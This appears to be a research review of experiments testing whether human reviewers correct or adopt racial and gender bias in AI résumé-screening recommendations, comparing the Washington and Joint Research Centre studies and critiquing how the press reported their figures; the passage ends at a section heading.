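# Experiments on whether people correct or adopt biased AI recommendations when choosing job candidates

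## What the experiments ask and how they measure the answer

Many employers use AI tools that compare résumés with a job description and recommend candidates, and a person then decides whom to interview. The large language models behind many of these tools are biased against some races, genders and people with disabilities, according to the University of Washington (2025). Employers and vendors often answer that a person makes the final choice. Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups ran experiments to find out how much that person protects applicants from the bias.

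The experiments test the claim that a person who can overrule a biased screening tool will prevent its bias from affecting applicants. Workday, a large maker of personnel software, relies on a version of this claim. Four people are suing the company, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age, disability and gender. Workday calls the allegations false and adds in *Trust by Design* that its AI makes no hiring decisions and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". The case was still open in January 2026. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

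European law builds on the same idea. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act counts hiring systems as high-risk. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, which aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (*Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

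The reviewer is the person who sees the AI's recommendation and makes the choice. Being able to overrule the AI helps an applicant only if the reviewer does so in the right cases. Finding out whether reviewers do takes evidence about their choices, which neither the vendor's assurance nor the statute provides.

### One review, step by step

The task in the University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the review step well. A reviewer reads a short description of a job, such as nurse practitioner, and sees five candidates, each with a name, a work history and a few outside interests. The screen shows which of them the AI recommends. The reviewer has four minutes to pick three people to interview. That allows about a minute for each serious résumé, a pace the experimenters chose to resemble real screening.

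Two of the qualified candidates are White men and two are, for instance, Black men. The fifth candidate has experience in the wrong occupation and is included partly to catch reviewers who are not paying attention. If the AI recommends both White candidates, the reviewer can still choose three of the four qualified people and must reject one. Whether the reviewer rejects a Black or a White candidate, nobody could call that single decision discriminatory, because the four résumés are about equally good.

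A biased recommendation favours candidates of one group over equally qualified candidates of another. Each one can look reasonable to the reviewer, and the pattern shows only when someone counts how many candidates from each group were chosen across hundreds of decisions. Finding out whether people correct or adopt the bias therefore takes an experiment.

### The common design

In the basic design, reviewers make the same kind of choice with no AI, with an unbiased AI and with a biased AI. The condition without AI shows what reviewers prefer on their own. The condition with an unbiased AI tests whether advice itself changes behaviour, since people might read less carefully once they have a recommendation. If reviewers choose evenly between groups of candidates in these two conditions but favour the group the biased AI recommends more often in the third, the bias in the advice is the likely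 cause.

To test whether reviewers adopt the AI's bias, an experiment has to use equally good candidates or account for the differences between them in the analysis. When the candidates are equally good, the reviewer has no job-related reason to prefer the group that the AI prefers. Wilson and colleagues asked 40 people to score invented work histories, then used the four with the closest scores for each job.

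But when candidates are matched on quality, a reviewer who follows the AI still gets an equally good candidate, and nothing on the résumés contradicts the advice. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone visibly worse. These experiments are therefore informative about bias in close choices among candidates any sensible employer would interview, and much less informative about crude errors.

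Some studies lack part of the design. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) compared a biased algorithm with an unbiased one but had no group that worked unaided. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed the records of working recruiters who chose, for each job, whether to look at the AI's list. The jobs where they looked may differ from the jobs where they did not, which makes it harder to tell what effect the list had.

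Even the experiments that share the full design differ in three ways that matter when one compares their numbers.

The experiments differ in the kind of AI they use. Wilson and colleagues simulated one by writing recommendations with a set rate of bias and presenting them as an AI's output. An experimenter can make a simulated AI favour White candidates for some reviewers and non-White candidates for others at equal rates, which no vendor's product offers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the experiment of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead used working models trained on data about real people. A trained model's bias comes from its data and inputs. Its recommendations may also help predict who will perform well, so a reviewer who overrules them can reduce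 accuracy as well as bias.

The form of the choice also differs. Reviewers in the Washington task chose three candidates from each slate, the set of candidates shown together, while those in the Joint Research Centre task chose one candidate from each pair. The same reported percentage therefore represents different amounts of harm. Wilson and colleagues count how often reviewers pick a White majority, meaning two White candidates and one non-White. If that happens in 80 of 100 slates, and reviewers pick one White candidate in each of the other 20, White candidates get 180 of the 300 interview places, or 60%. If reviewers choose the White candidate in 80 of 100 pairs, White candidates get 80% of the places.

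The Washington participants came from Prolific, a website where members of the public do paid studies, while the Joint Research Centre recruited professionals from personnel departments and banks. Reporting sometimes confuses the two groups. Norton (2026) used the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* for a result that came from the Prolific participants.

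### What reviewers might do with advice

Psychologists had named several habits people have when dealing with machines long before anyone tested for those habits with hiring software, and each habit leads to a different prediction.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other information. It can cause what Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach call omission and commission errors. In hiring, a reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a strong applicant because the tool failed to flag her, and a commission error by accepting a poor recommendation despite contrary evidence in the résumé. If automation bias drives reviewers' choices, those choices should follow the AI's recommendations whether they favor or disfavor White candidates. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is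 the only psychological bias the Act mentions by name.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. An averse reviewer chooses much as she would have chosen alone. This protects applicants from a biased AI, but it also means that a fair one will do little to restrain any prejudices of her own. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that attempts to correct automation bias can lead people to this opposite error.

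Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more readily when it agrees with one's own stereotypes or preferences. If reviewers do this, an AI that favours the group they already prefer should shift their choices a good deal, and more than an equally biased AI that favours the other group. This may be the worst case for hiring, because reviewers would correct the AI's bias only when they don't share it.

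If an experiment uses only an AI biased in one direction, it is hard to tell selective adherence from automation bias, because a reviewer who follows a recommendation for a White candidate might be deferring to the AI or agreeing with it. To distinguish the two, researchers also need to test an AI biased in the other direction or measure each reviewer's preferences separately.

### Adherence and pass-through

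The most obvious measure is adherence, or how often the reviewer's choice agrees with the AI's recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, uses this rate to measure automation bias. Adherence is easy to compute, but it is also easy to misread because people sometimes agree with an AI by chance. Someone who flips a coin between two candidates will match the AI half the time. In the Washington task, someone who ignores the AI and picks three of the four qualified candidates at random will select any given recommended candidate 75% of the time.

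Pass-through avoids this problem. It is the shift in reviewers' choices caused by the AI, divided by the shift that full adherence would cause:

pass-through = (rate with the AI − rate alone) ÷ (AI's rate − rate alone)

In an invented example, reviewers see many pairs of equally qualified candidates, one from group A and one from group B. Working alone, they choose the group A candidate 50% of the time. An AI then recommends the group A candidate in 80% of pairs, and the reviewers' rate rises to 74%. If they had always followed the AI, their rate would have risen 30 points, to 80%. It rose 24 points, so pass-through is (74 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.8, meaning that four-fifths of the AI's tilt carried over into the reviewers' choices.

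A value of 0 would mean that the reviewers blocked the bias completely, and a value of 1 that they left it unchanged. Negative values are possible if reviewers react against the AI and end up favouring group B. Values above 1 are also possible, because selective adherence can make the reviewers and the AI together more biased than the AI alone. For example, if reviewers accept every recommendation for group A but flip a coin whenever the AI recommends group B, they will choose group A in 90% of pairs, more often than the AI does, and pass-through will be 1.33.

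Adherence cannot be calculated from pass-through, or pass-through from adherence. In the example with a pass-through of 0.8, the reviewers chose group A in 74 of every 100 pairs. If the AI had recommended group A in all 74, and the reviewers also followed it in all 20 pairs where it recommended group B, adherence is 94%. If they instead chose group A in all 20 of those pairs and in only 54 of the other 80, adherence is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In both cases group B's applicants are chosen in 26 of every 100 pairs, so as a group they are equally badly off.

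Low adherence is only weak evidence that a biased AI does little harm. If an AI recommends the group A candidate in all 1,000 pairs and reviewers mostly ignore it, they might choose group A 550 times instead of 500. Adherence is then 55% and pass-through only 0.1, but 50 jobs have moved from group B to group A. Group B's selection rate is now about 82% of group A's, just above the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for acceptable ratios and that Kaya and Bogers also use. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals picked the candidate with the clearly better AI grade only about 55% of the time, yet Gaudeul and colleagues still found that the discriminatory AI shifted choices away from women and Italians.

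This report calculates pass-through from the experimenters' published rates to compare studies. The calculation requires a condition without AI, so it isn't possible for every study. When the AI's rate is close to what reviewers would have chosen anyway, a small error in either rate produces a large change in the ratio. Pass-through is also an average across reviewers, so a value of 0.5 could come from a thousand people who each move halfway toward the AI's recommendations, or from five hundred who copy them and five hundred who ignore them.

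The published results support three interpretations. Wilson and colleagues conclude that reviewers largely adopt the AI's bias, whichever group it favours. Gaudeul and colleagues describe reviewers who combine the AI's bias with their own preferences, so even a fair AI does not guarantee fair choices. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, and later Kaya and Bogers, offer evidence that reviewers can reduce an AI's bias by editing its scores or searching beyond its list.

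## The view that reviewers take over the AI's bias

The best evidence that reviewers adopt an AI's bias comes from the Washington experiment, in which Wilson and colleagues showed some reviewers advice that favoured White candidates and others advice that favoured non-White candidates just as strongly. When choosing candidates for well-paid jobs, reviewers moved about four-fifths of the way towards severely biased advice, whichever group it favoured. If they had accepted only advice that suited their own prejudices, they should have moved much further in one direction than the other.

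### Who took part and what they saw

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and got usable data from 528. The average age was 39, about 70% were White, and most had at least a little experience of hiring or managing people.

Each reviewer judged four slates, either all for high-status jobs or all for low-status ones. The eight high-status jobs paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year and included computer systems analyst and construction manager. The eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. Wilson and colleagues split the jobs this way because Americans tend to associate race with status. Recommending White men therefore matches a common stereotype when the job is systems analyst but contradicts it when the job is housekeeper.

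Each slate followed the pattern of the nurse practitioner example. The qualified non-White men were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and each reviewer saw only one of these groups. Names and the clubs listed under outside interests signalled race. For example, a Black candidate might have been treasurer of a Black student union. White candidates' résumés did not state a race, since a "White student union" would have suggested White supremacism.

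A green tick marked each candidate the AI recommended, and a red cross marked the rest. The AI never recommended the unqualified man. The researchers told reviewers they were studying whether AI tools choose as people do and whether the tools save time. They explained the real purpose only at the end.

The first slate came without advice. The other three came in random order:

- On the neutral slate, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
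- On the severely biased slate, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.
- On the moderately biased slate, it favoured one race at a rate taken from real language models.

### How the researchers set the moderate bias

Wilson and colleagues invented the severe bias as an extreme case. They wanted the moderate bias to be close to that of a tool an employer might actually buy, so they measured the bias in three embedding models. An embedding model is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A screening tool can use such a model to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description.

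According to the preprint's appendix, Wilson and colleagues combined each of the experiment's 64 work histories with every pairing of their candidate names and a selection of outside interests, producing 16,384 résumés. They scored each résumé against descriptions of the job it was written for, kept the best-matching 10%, and counted how many of those belonged to White candidates. Each group had the same number of names attached to the same work histories, so a model whose scores didn't depend on race would have put about as many résumés from each group in the top 10%.

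For high-status jobs, the models gave White candidates 83.5% of the top places when comparing them with Black candidates, 76.5% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. For low-status jobs, the figures were 83%, 69.5% and 77%. The researchers used these rates for the moderately biased AI that favoured White candidates, and reversed them to make an AI that favoured non-White candidates equally often. The method came from an earlier study in which models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington.

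The label "moderate" is imprecise because each of those rates is an average of two rates that are sometimes far apart. In the high-status comparison of White and Black candidates, the White share was 69% for jobs whose workforce resembles the US population and 98% for the others. In the comparison with Hispanic candidates, it was 47% and 75%. So the moderately biased AI sometimes excluded Black candidates almost completely and sometimes favored Hispanic ones very slightly. The three models are also not fully independent, since their makers built all of them on the same underlying model.

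The paper's labels for bias, "congruent" and "incongruent" with stereotypes, can mislead readers because they mean different things for moderate and severe bias. In low-status jobs, "congruent/moderate" advice favours White candidates, as the real models did, while "congruent/severe" advice favours non-White candidates, in line with the stereotype. As a result, reviewers for low-status jobs saw an AI that favoured one group on one slate and the other group on another, while reviewers for high-status jobs saw it favour the same group both times.

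### From 2,300 trials to 1,526

The experiment began with 2,300 trials, four slates for each of 575 people. Wilson and colleagues removed 345 in which the reviewer picked the unqualified candidate, which they took as a sign of inattention. They then found that their first wave of participants had seen recommendations at the wrong rates on the neutral and moderate slates, and they removed those trials too. That left 1,526 trials, about two-thirds of the original number.

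They kept the first wave's trials with no AI and with severe bias, because the answers did not differ significantly from those of later participants. This seems reasonable, though it means they dropped first-wave trials from the evidence on moderate bias but not from the evidence on severe bias.

Removing the inattentive trials could have shifted the results in either direction. It excluded trials in which a reviewer accepted both of the AI's picks and then carelessly added the unqualified man, as well as trials in which a reviewer took one candidate from each group and then made the same mistake.

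### The results

The table shows Wilson and colleagues' statistical estimates of the probability that a reviewer picked a White majority, beside the rate at which the AI's advice favoured White candidates. The AI rates for moderate bias are averages over the three racial comparisons.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: reviewers | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: reviewers |
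|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate, towards non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The preprint and the published paper have different subtitles but print the same results, down to one misplaced decimal point.

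Pass-through for the severe conditions in high-status jobs is easy to work out:

towards White candidates: (90.4 − 49.3) ÷ (100 − 49.3) = 0.81

towards non-White candidates: (9.3 − 49.3) ÷ (0 − 49.3) = 0.81

Human review removed about a fifth of the AI's bias and let the rest through. In low-status jobs, pass-through was 0.74 towards White candidates and 0.67 towards non-White ones. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the two figures swap if pass-through is measured from the neutral slates instead of the unaided ones. The high-status figures are 0.81 either way.

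Reviewers resisted the AI's bias somewhat more for low-status jobs than for high-status ones, though still less than one might expect from a review. Perhaps the AI's changes of direction made it look unreliable, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

Under moderate bias, pass-through was about 1.05 in three of the four conditions and 0.83 in the other, which at face value means that review removed none of the bias in most cases. These figures are less certain than those for severe bias. The AI's rate was only about 18 to 35 points from the rate reviewers chose alone, so in the high-status jobs an error of five points in the reviewers' rate would change pass-through by about 0.2. Each moderate condition differed significantly from either the unaided or the neutral slates, but only one differed significantly from both. All four severe conditions differed clearly from both.

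Wilson and colleagues also point out that reviewers' rates differed significantly from the AI's only under severe bias. Some of this apparent resistance to extreme bias may just be noise, because when the AI recommends White candidates every time, any lapse or stray preference can only lower reviewers' rate of choosing them below 100%.

#### What this meant for candidates

When reviewers pick a White majority in 90.4% of slates, each qualified White man has about a 95% chance of an interview and each qualified non-White man has about a 55% chance. Non-White candidates are therefore selected at 58% of the White rate, far below the 80% that regulators use as a rule of thumb.

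The moderate case may matter more to employers, since it is meant to resemble real tools. When 75% of slates have a White majority, each White candidate has an 87.5% chance of selection and each non-White candidate 62.5%, a ratio of 71%, which is also below 80%. Without AI, the chance was about 75% for both groups. An employer whose reviewers treat the groups evenly could therefore add a moderately biased tool, have a person check it, and end up with selection rates that could lead to a discrimination claim.

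#### Whether something other than the AI could explain it

Wilson and colleagues always presented the slate without AI first, so that earlier advice would not influence the unaided choices. But reviewers were then more practised and more tired on the later slates, and a tired reviewer might rely more on any shortcut, including the AI's ticks and crosses.

Tiredness cannot explain the main result, because it would not push one set of reviewers towards White candidates and another set away from them. The neutral slates are further evidence against tiredness, because they came in random order among the biased ones and reviewers' choices on them stayed near even. Reviewers might still have followed the AI less on a first slate than on a third, but the experiment cannot test this because no first slate came with AI recommendations.

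Another worry is that the unaided choices may not have been even between the groups. Wilson and colleagues describe them as even mainly because they did not differ significantly from choices on the neutral slates. Reviewers working alone picked a White majority 49.3% of the time for high-status jobs, which is almost even, but only 41.4% of the time for low-status jobs. Going by the coefficients in the preprint's appendix, the low-status figure is roughly two and a half standard errors below an even split, before any correction for multiple comparisons. These reviewers may have been mildly inclined to see non-White men as suited to low-paid work.

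If so, selective adherence predicts that they would have followed the AI more readily when it also favoured non-White candidates for those jobs. The two low-status pass-through figures show that they did not do so consistently. The swing is also so large that such preferences are unlikely to have mattered much. The same people who leaned slightly towards non-White candidates when choosing alone chose White majorities in 84.8% of slates when the AI strongly favoured White men.

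The résumés were not perfectly matched in quality either. Only about five people rated each work history in the preliminary check, and the four chosen for home health aide still differed noticeably. Real differences would give reviewers a reason to ignore the AI, so reviewers probably adopted its bias less than they would have if the candidates had been equally qualified.

#### Whether it depended on the reviewer

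Wilson and colleagues measured reviewer characteristics that might have protected candidates from the AI's bias: hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, explicit beliefs about race and status, and automatic associations between race and status. The researchers dropped all of them from the statistical model because none improved its fit. Whether the non-White candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic also made no detectable difference.

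In a separate calculation in the preprint's appendix, the AI's recommendation, alone and in combination with job status, accounted for about 91% of the variation that the statistical model could explain. Hiring experience accounted for 0.5%. Much of the combined effect comes from the labelling quirk described above, since "congruent" severe advice meant opposite things in the two kinds of job, but it is still an effect of the advice.

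In another analysis in the same appendix, designed for prediction, reviewers' explicit beliefs did have some predictive value, and their automatic associations had a little. But the model's predictions were wrong on about a third of the trials not used to train it. These results would be little help to an employer who wanted to use a questionnaire to find reviewers immune to bias.

### What "90%" measures

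People often misstate the experiment's best-known number, 90%. It is the share of slates in which most of the people picked came from the group the AI favoured, when the bias was severe and the job was high-status (90.4% for White candidates and 90.7% for non-White candidates). The share was 84.8% and 86.2% for low-status jobs, and between 70% and 77% under moderate bias.

According to University of Washington publicity, reviewers' choices under severe bias "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time". That is defensible for the high-status jobs, where picking a majority from the favoured group meant accepting both of the AI's recommended candidates. Adherence was higher, at about 95%, when counted by individual candidate, because a reviewer who rejected one recommended man still had to take the other.

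But neither figure measures how much the AI changed reviewers' choices, because reviewers working alone would have picked the same two men in about half of the slates. Severe bias changed the majority in about 40% of high-status slates.

The trade press wrongly presented the 90% figure as a finding about recruiters. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, wrote that "human recruiters" largely adopt the biases of their tools, and Norton put recruiters and the 90% together in a headline. The participants were members of the public who screened invented résumés for a well-paid job. They accepted both picks of a severely biased AI about nine times in ten, compared with about five times in ten by chance. They had nothing to lose by following the AI, because the candidates were equally good and nobody was hiring for a real job.

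Norton also writes that the AI's advice changed reviewers' idea of what a qualified candidate looks like, but the experiment didn't measure this. Reviewers may have come to see the recommended men as better, or they may have seen four similar résumés and followed the AI's ticks. We can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and the two explanations would call for different remedies.

### Reviewers who thought little of the advice

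After the task, the researchers asked reviewers how good the AI's recommendations were and how important they had been to their decisions. Only 8% called them poor and 15% called them unimportant. One would expect reviewers who gave these answers to have chosen much as they would have without the AI.

Even among reviewers who called the AI's advice poor, the probability of choosing a majority of White candidates for high-status jobs was 44.6 percentage points lower when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates than when reviewers had no AI advice.

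Severe advice that matched the stereotype, by recommending White men for high-status jobs or non-White men for low-status ones, moved the choices of reviewers who called the advice unimportant by only 4 points on average. Equally severe advice that contradicted the stereotype moved their choices by 49.3 points, about as much as those of reviewers who considered the advice important. Norton's article mentions the shift of nearly 50 points but leaves out the 4-point shift.

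Wilson and colleagues suggest that these reviewers could recognise and discount a familiar kind of bias but missed an unfamiliar kind. This is the reverse of selective adherence. If it holds up, awareness of ordinary racism would give some protection against an AI that reproduces it, but none against an AI with some other pattern of bias.

I would not rely much on this, because reviewers gave their ratings after choosing, and someone who had ignored the advice would naturally call it unimportant.

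That could explain the 4-point shift, though not the 49-point one. The groups are also tiny. If the 8% who called the advice poor were spread evenly over the conditions, the 44.6-point figure is based on about ten people. Wilson and colleagues present this part of the analysis as exploratory, to guide what to test next.

The University of Washington quotes Wilson saying that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The full results support a weaker claim, because most reviewers followed even severe bias, the most obvious kind in the experiment, which put two ticks beside one race and two crosses beside the other.

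### The implicit association test

An implicit association test (IAT) is a timed sorting task meant to measure automatic associations. In this version, people used two keys to sort faces or surnames by race and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status. Someone who associates White people with high status should sort faster when White faces or surnames share a key with high-status words. Some employers use IATs in unconscious bias training.

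The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to take the test before or after screening résumés. Those who screened first tended to favour White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. The interaction between task order and job status was significant (p = .006), so the effect of taking the test first depended on the job's status. None of the pairwise comparisons was significant, so the experiment does not reliably show which choices changed.

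In high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by an estimated 13.0 points and preference for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. For Asian candidates, the change came in low-status jobs, where preference for them fell by an estimated 12.6 points. All three shifts run against the stereotype, but the last one means fewer interviews for Asian applicants.

The University of Washington summarised this as bias dropping 13%, and HR Dive repeated it. Norton instead reported a 13% increase in picks of candidates "the AI was biased against", which the experiment doesn't support. Reviewers' choices shifted away from stereotypes about race and status, whatever the AI recommended. When an AI favours Black candidates for high-status jobs, a reviewer who moves away from the stereotype agrees with the AI more often.

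Wilson and colleagues conclude that the test can make people more resilient to biased advice. If so, taking the test first should have had a larger effect when the advice was biased than when it was neutral or absent. The preprint's appendix reports no detectable difference in the test's effect on stereotyped choices across the AI conditions (p = .62), though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. For now, the result is weak evidence that a five-minute exercise can make choices less stereotyped, and it remains unclear whether the exercise reduces the influence of biased AI advice.

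It is also unclear why the test would work. Reviewers' scores on it did not predict their choices, so it may have helped only by reminding them that stereotypes exist. If so, other kinds of training or warning might work equally well.

### The argument about autonomy

Most discussion of biased hiring tools concerns the harm to applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written for the Brookings Institution, that the tools also harm reviewers by undermining their autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to make one's own decisions without coercion or hidden influence. Reviewers who chose White and non-White candidates evenly when alone chose mostly White candidates with one AI and mostly non-White candidates with another. Nobody told them that race was driving the recommendations. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the AI's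 preferences replaced the reviewers' own without their knowledge.

The argument depends on an assumption that Wilson and Caliskan state explicitly, that people's unaided choices express their own beliefs and values. This is plausible for a reviewer who cares about treating groups equally, but less so for one who saw four good candidates and would have been happy with any three. Her choices are evenly split because she is indifferent, so following the AI's recommendation doesn't override any value she holds. An even split across hundreds of slates could come from either kind of reviewer.

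The reviewers who dismissed the advice but followed it anyway are better evidence of lost autonomy than the 90% figure. They seem to have been wrong about how they made their decisions, as one would expect if people cannot see what is influencing them. Unfortunately, they were also the smallest group in the experiment.

Wilson and Caliskan also write that people could not adequately identify the AI's bias, but the experiment shows only that they did not correct it. The survey covered the quality and importance of the recommendations but not whether reviewers had noticed any racial pattern, so some may have noticed one and gone along with it.

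Wilson and Caliskan conclude that requiring a human in the process is not enough. They want more money for assessing how AI systems affect the people who use them, incentives for responsible development, and laws that cover unintentional harm. They contrast Colorado's AI law, which targets both intended and unintended discrimination, with the law Texas passed in 2025, which makes developers and users of AI liable only if they meant to discriminate. The moderate bias in the experiment came from models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody designed to prefer White men, so a law that requires intent would not cover it, and most reviewers would miss it.

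The researchers still do not recommend automatic hiring. Wilson and colleagues say that people should stay in the process because they are flexible, can be held accountable and have moral capacities that an AI lacks. A rejected applicant can also ask a person for reasons and dispute them. These are good reasons to keep a reviewer, even one who does not filter out bias, but an employer who accepts them still needs another way to control that bias. Wilson and colleagues propose testing the person and the AI together, since a fairness test of either one alone would not have revealed the bias seen here, and the reviewers passed when they worked without advice.

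If reviewers take over the AI's bias, fair decisions depend largely on the AI itself. Wilson told the University of Washington that this has "a bright side", because reviewers are more likely to make unbiased decisions if developers tune their models well. The high-status results fit this only in part. Reviewers chose evenly with a neutral AI, but they had also chosen evenly with no AI, so the neutral advice had no prejudice to correct. Testing whether fair advice can restrain reviewers who start out favouring one group would require an experiment with such reviewers.

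## The view that reviewers mix the AI's bias with their own preferences

Many reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment started out favouring one group. Without AI, the professionals chose women slightly more often than similar men, and the Germans among them chose Germans more often than similar Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues could therefore study how an AI's bias interacts with a reviewer's own, and they conclude that the two combine.

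The experiment supports that conclusion, though the effects are small. The evidence is much weaker for the same researchers' further claim that professionals followed the AI more often when it agreed with them.

### Real applicants and real money

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that they followed experimental economists' strong norm against deceiving participants. They therefore could not simulate an AI, as the Washington researchers did. They needed applicants who had done some work, a model that could predict how well the applicants had done it, and employers who would gain or lose money through their choices.

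The applicants were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. In February 2023, each spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. They got 61 sums right on average, with scores ranging from 18 to 120. They would earn a wage for this only if a professional later hired them. They also played an investment game for a parallel experiment on lending, reported details such as their age, education and income, and answered five questions about the adding task. The researchers turned those five answers into an "interview score", though no applicant had an interview.

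The researchers then trained models on these results. Each was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the hiring models predicted whether an applicant would score in the top 30%. The "generic" model used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to correct the training data but could not get satisfactory results for both attributes at the same time.

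Some of the experts who later discussed the project pointed out that leaving out gender does not guarantee equal treatment. If men in the data have higher incomes, a model that rewards income will still tend to favour men. In this experiment, a fair AI is one that gives no grade for gender or nationality.

The generic hiring model classified 91% of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5%, compared with about 70% for a model that rejected everyone. The first two figures are probably too high because the researchers set no applicants aside for a final test. The professionals later chose among the same people whose results were used to train the models.

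In the third step, in the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals made the choices. Half worked in personnel and half in banking. The personnel staff were split equally between Italy and Germany, and the bankers almost equally. About four-fifths of the personnel staff had at least three years' experience. The researchers screened out nearly a third of those who began the hiring version because they failed questions about how it worked. Of the 706 who remained, 235 worked without AI, 235 with the fair AI and 236 with the generic one.

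Each professional first said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured. They then made twelve choices, each between two applicants who usually differed in gender or nationality, but not both. Personnel staff earned four points for each sum that one of their hires solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. These earnings averaged about €6.

The AI graded each applicant on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses, both overall and for each characteristic. Professionals also saw a table of the characteristics it favoured. The generic hiring AI gave high importance to being male and low importance to being German.

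The researchers warned users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair AI that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. Before starting, both groups had to answer questions about whether their AI discriminated and whether they had to follow it. The Washington reviewers had no such warning.

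### Neither AI had much influence on individual choices

Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Assuming they would have chosen that applicant about half the time without the AI, the pass-through was roughly 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for well-paid jobs under severe bias in the Washington experiment.

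The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. They followed even the fair AI at close to the 50% rate expected by chance, so a warning about the generic AI had almost no room to lower adherence. The result therefore can't show that they didn't care about the warning.

Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money. The table gives the average number of correct sums in the hiring version.

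| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the AI graded higher | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

At four points per sum, a personnel professional would have earned about 84 cents more, on top of roughly €6, by always following the generic AI, and about 22 cents more by always following the fair AI. The bank staff also missed out, since the applicants they chose repaid less than those the AI recommended.

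Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The label fits the generic AI reasonably well, because its advice was better than the professionals' own choices, even if the models' training makes it look better than it was. The label fits the fair hiring AI less well, because the applicants it favoured did only about 2% more sums than the ones the professionals chose, so ignoring its advice lost them little.

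A more mundane explanation is that the professionals' choices depended only loosely on anything they saw. The coefficients in the full report's annex, which pool hiring and lending, imply that when there was no AI, an applicant with a "very good" interview score beat an otherwise identical applicant with a "bad" one only about 60% of the time. The people the professionals hired did no better than people picked at random would have. Someone who responds this weakly to an interview score will probably respond weakly to an AI's grade too, whatever she thinks of algorithms.

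That may not have been carelessness. It is hard to tell from someone's income or age how fast they can add numbers, and the professionals got no feedback to learn from. Other features of the task, such as the money at stake and the chance to state their own preferences first, could have made them less compliant than the Washington reviewers. The experiment didn't vary any of these, so the reason for the gap is unknown.

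### How small shifts could still discriminate

Although the AI only weakly influenced each choice, it changed which groups did well. When professionals worked without AI, the annex coefficients imply that a woman was chosen over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues report in their 2024 conference paper that it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

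This is compatible with adherence of 55%, because the professionals started only four points from an even split. An AI that moved their choices by five or six points would reverse the preference.

Gaudeul and colleagues say in both the full report and the conference paper that the generic AI moved choices towards men. It is less certain that this reversed the existing bias against men and left women clearly worse off across all professionals. In the results chapter of the full report, they describe both AIs as reducing the bias, and report a reversal among male professionals in particular. In the conference paper, they describe a reversal for the whole sample. They present the estimates for each AI as graphs, not as a table of numbers.

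The starting preference for women was also significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so some of the apparent change to treating the genders evenly could be chance.

The results for nationality show the professionals' own preferences more clearly. Without AI, the same coefficients imply that German professionals chose the Italian in about 44% of pairs with one applicant from each country, while Italian professionals chose the Italian in about 51%. The generic AI, which graded German applicants higher, reduced Italian applicants' chances further. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' preference.

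This is the experiment's best evidence that a fair AI does not guarantee fair choices. The fair AI gave no grade for nationality, so it did not directly counteract the preferences of reviewers who cared about it. Professionals could not have favoured their compatriots if they had followed all its recommendations, but they followed few of them and still favoured their compatriots.

The influence of the separate grades is harder to explain. The generic AI gave much more weight to gender than to nationality, yet its gender grades had only a marginal effect on choices, while its nationality grades had a clear one. Perhaps professionals more readily accepted the nationality grades because more of them already preferred Germans. If so, they were adhering selectively, and the researchers had a more direct way to test for that.

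### Whether professionals followed the AI more when they agreed with it

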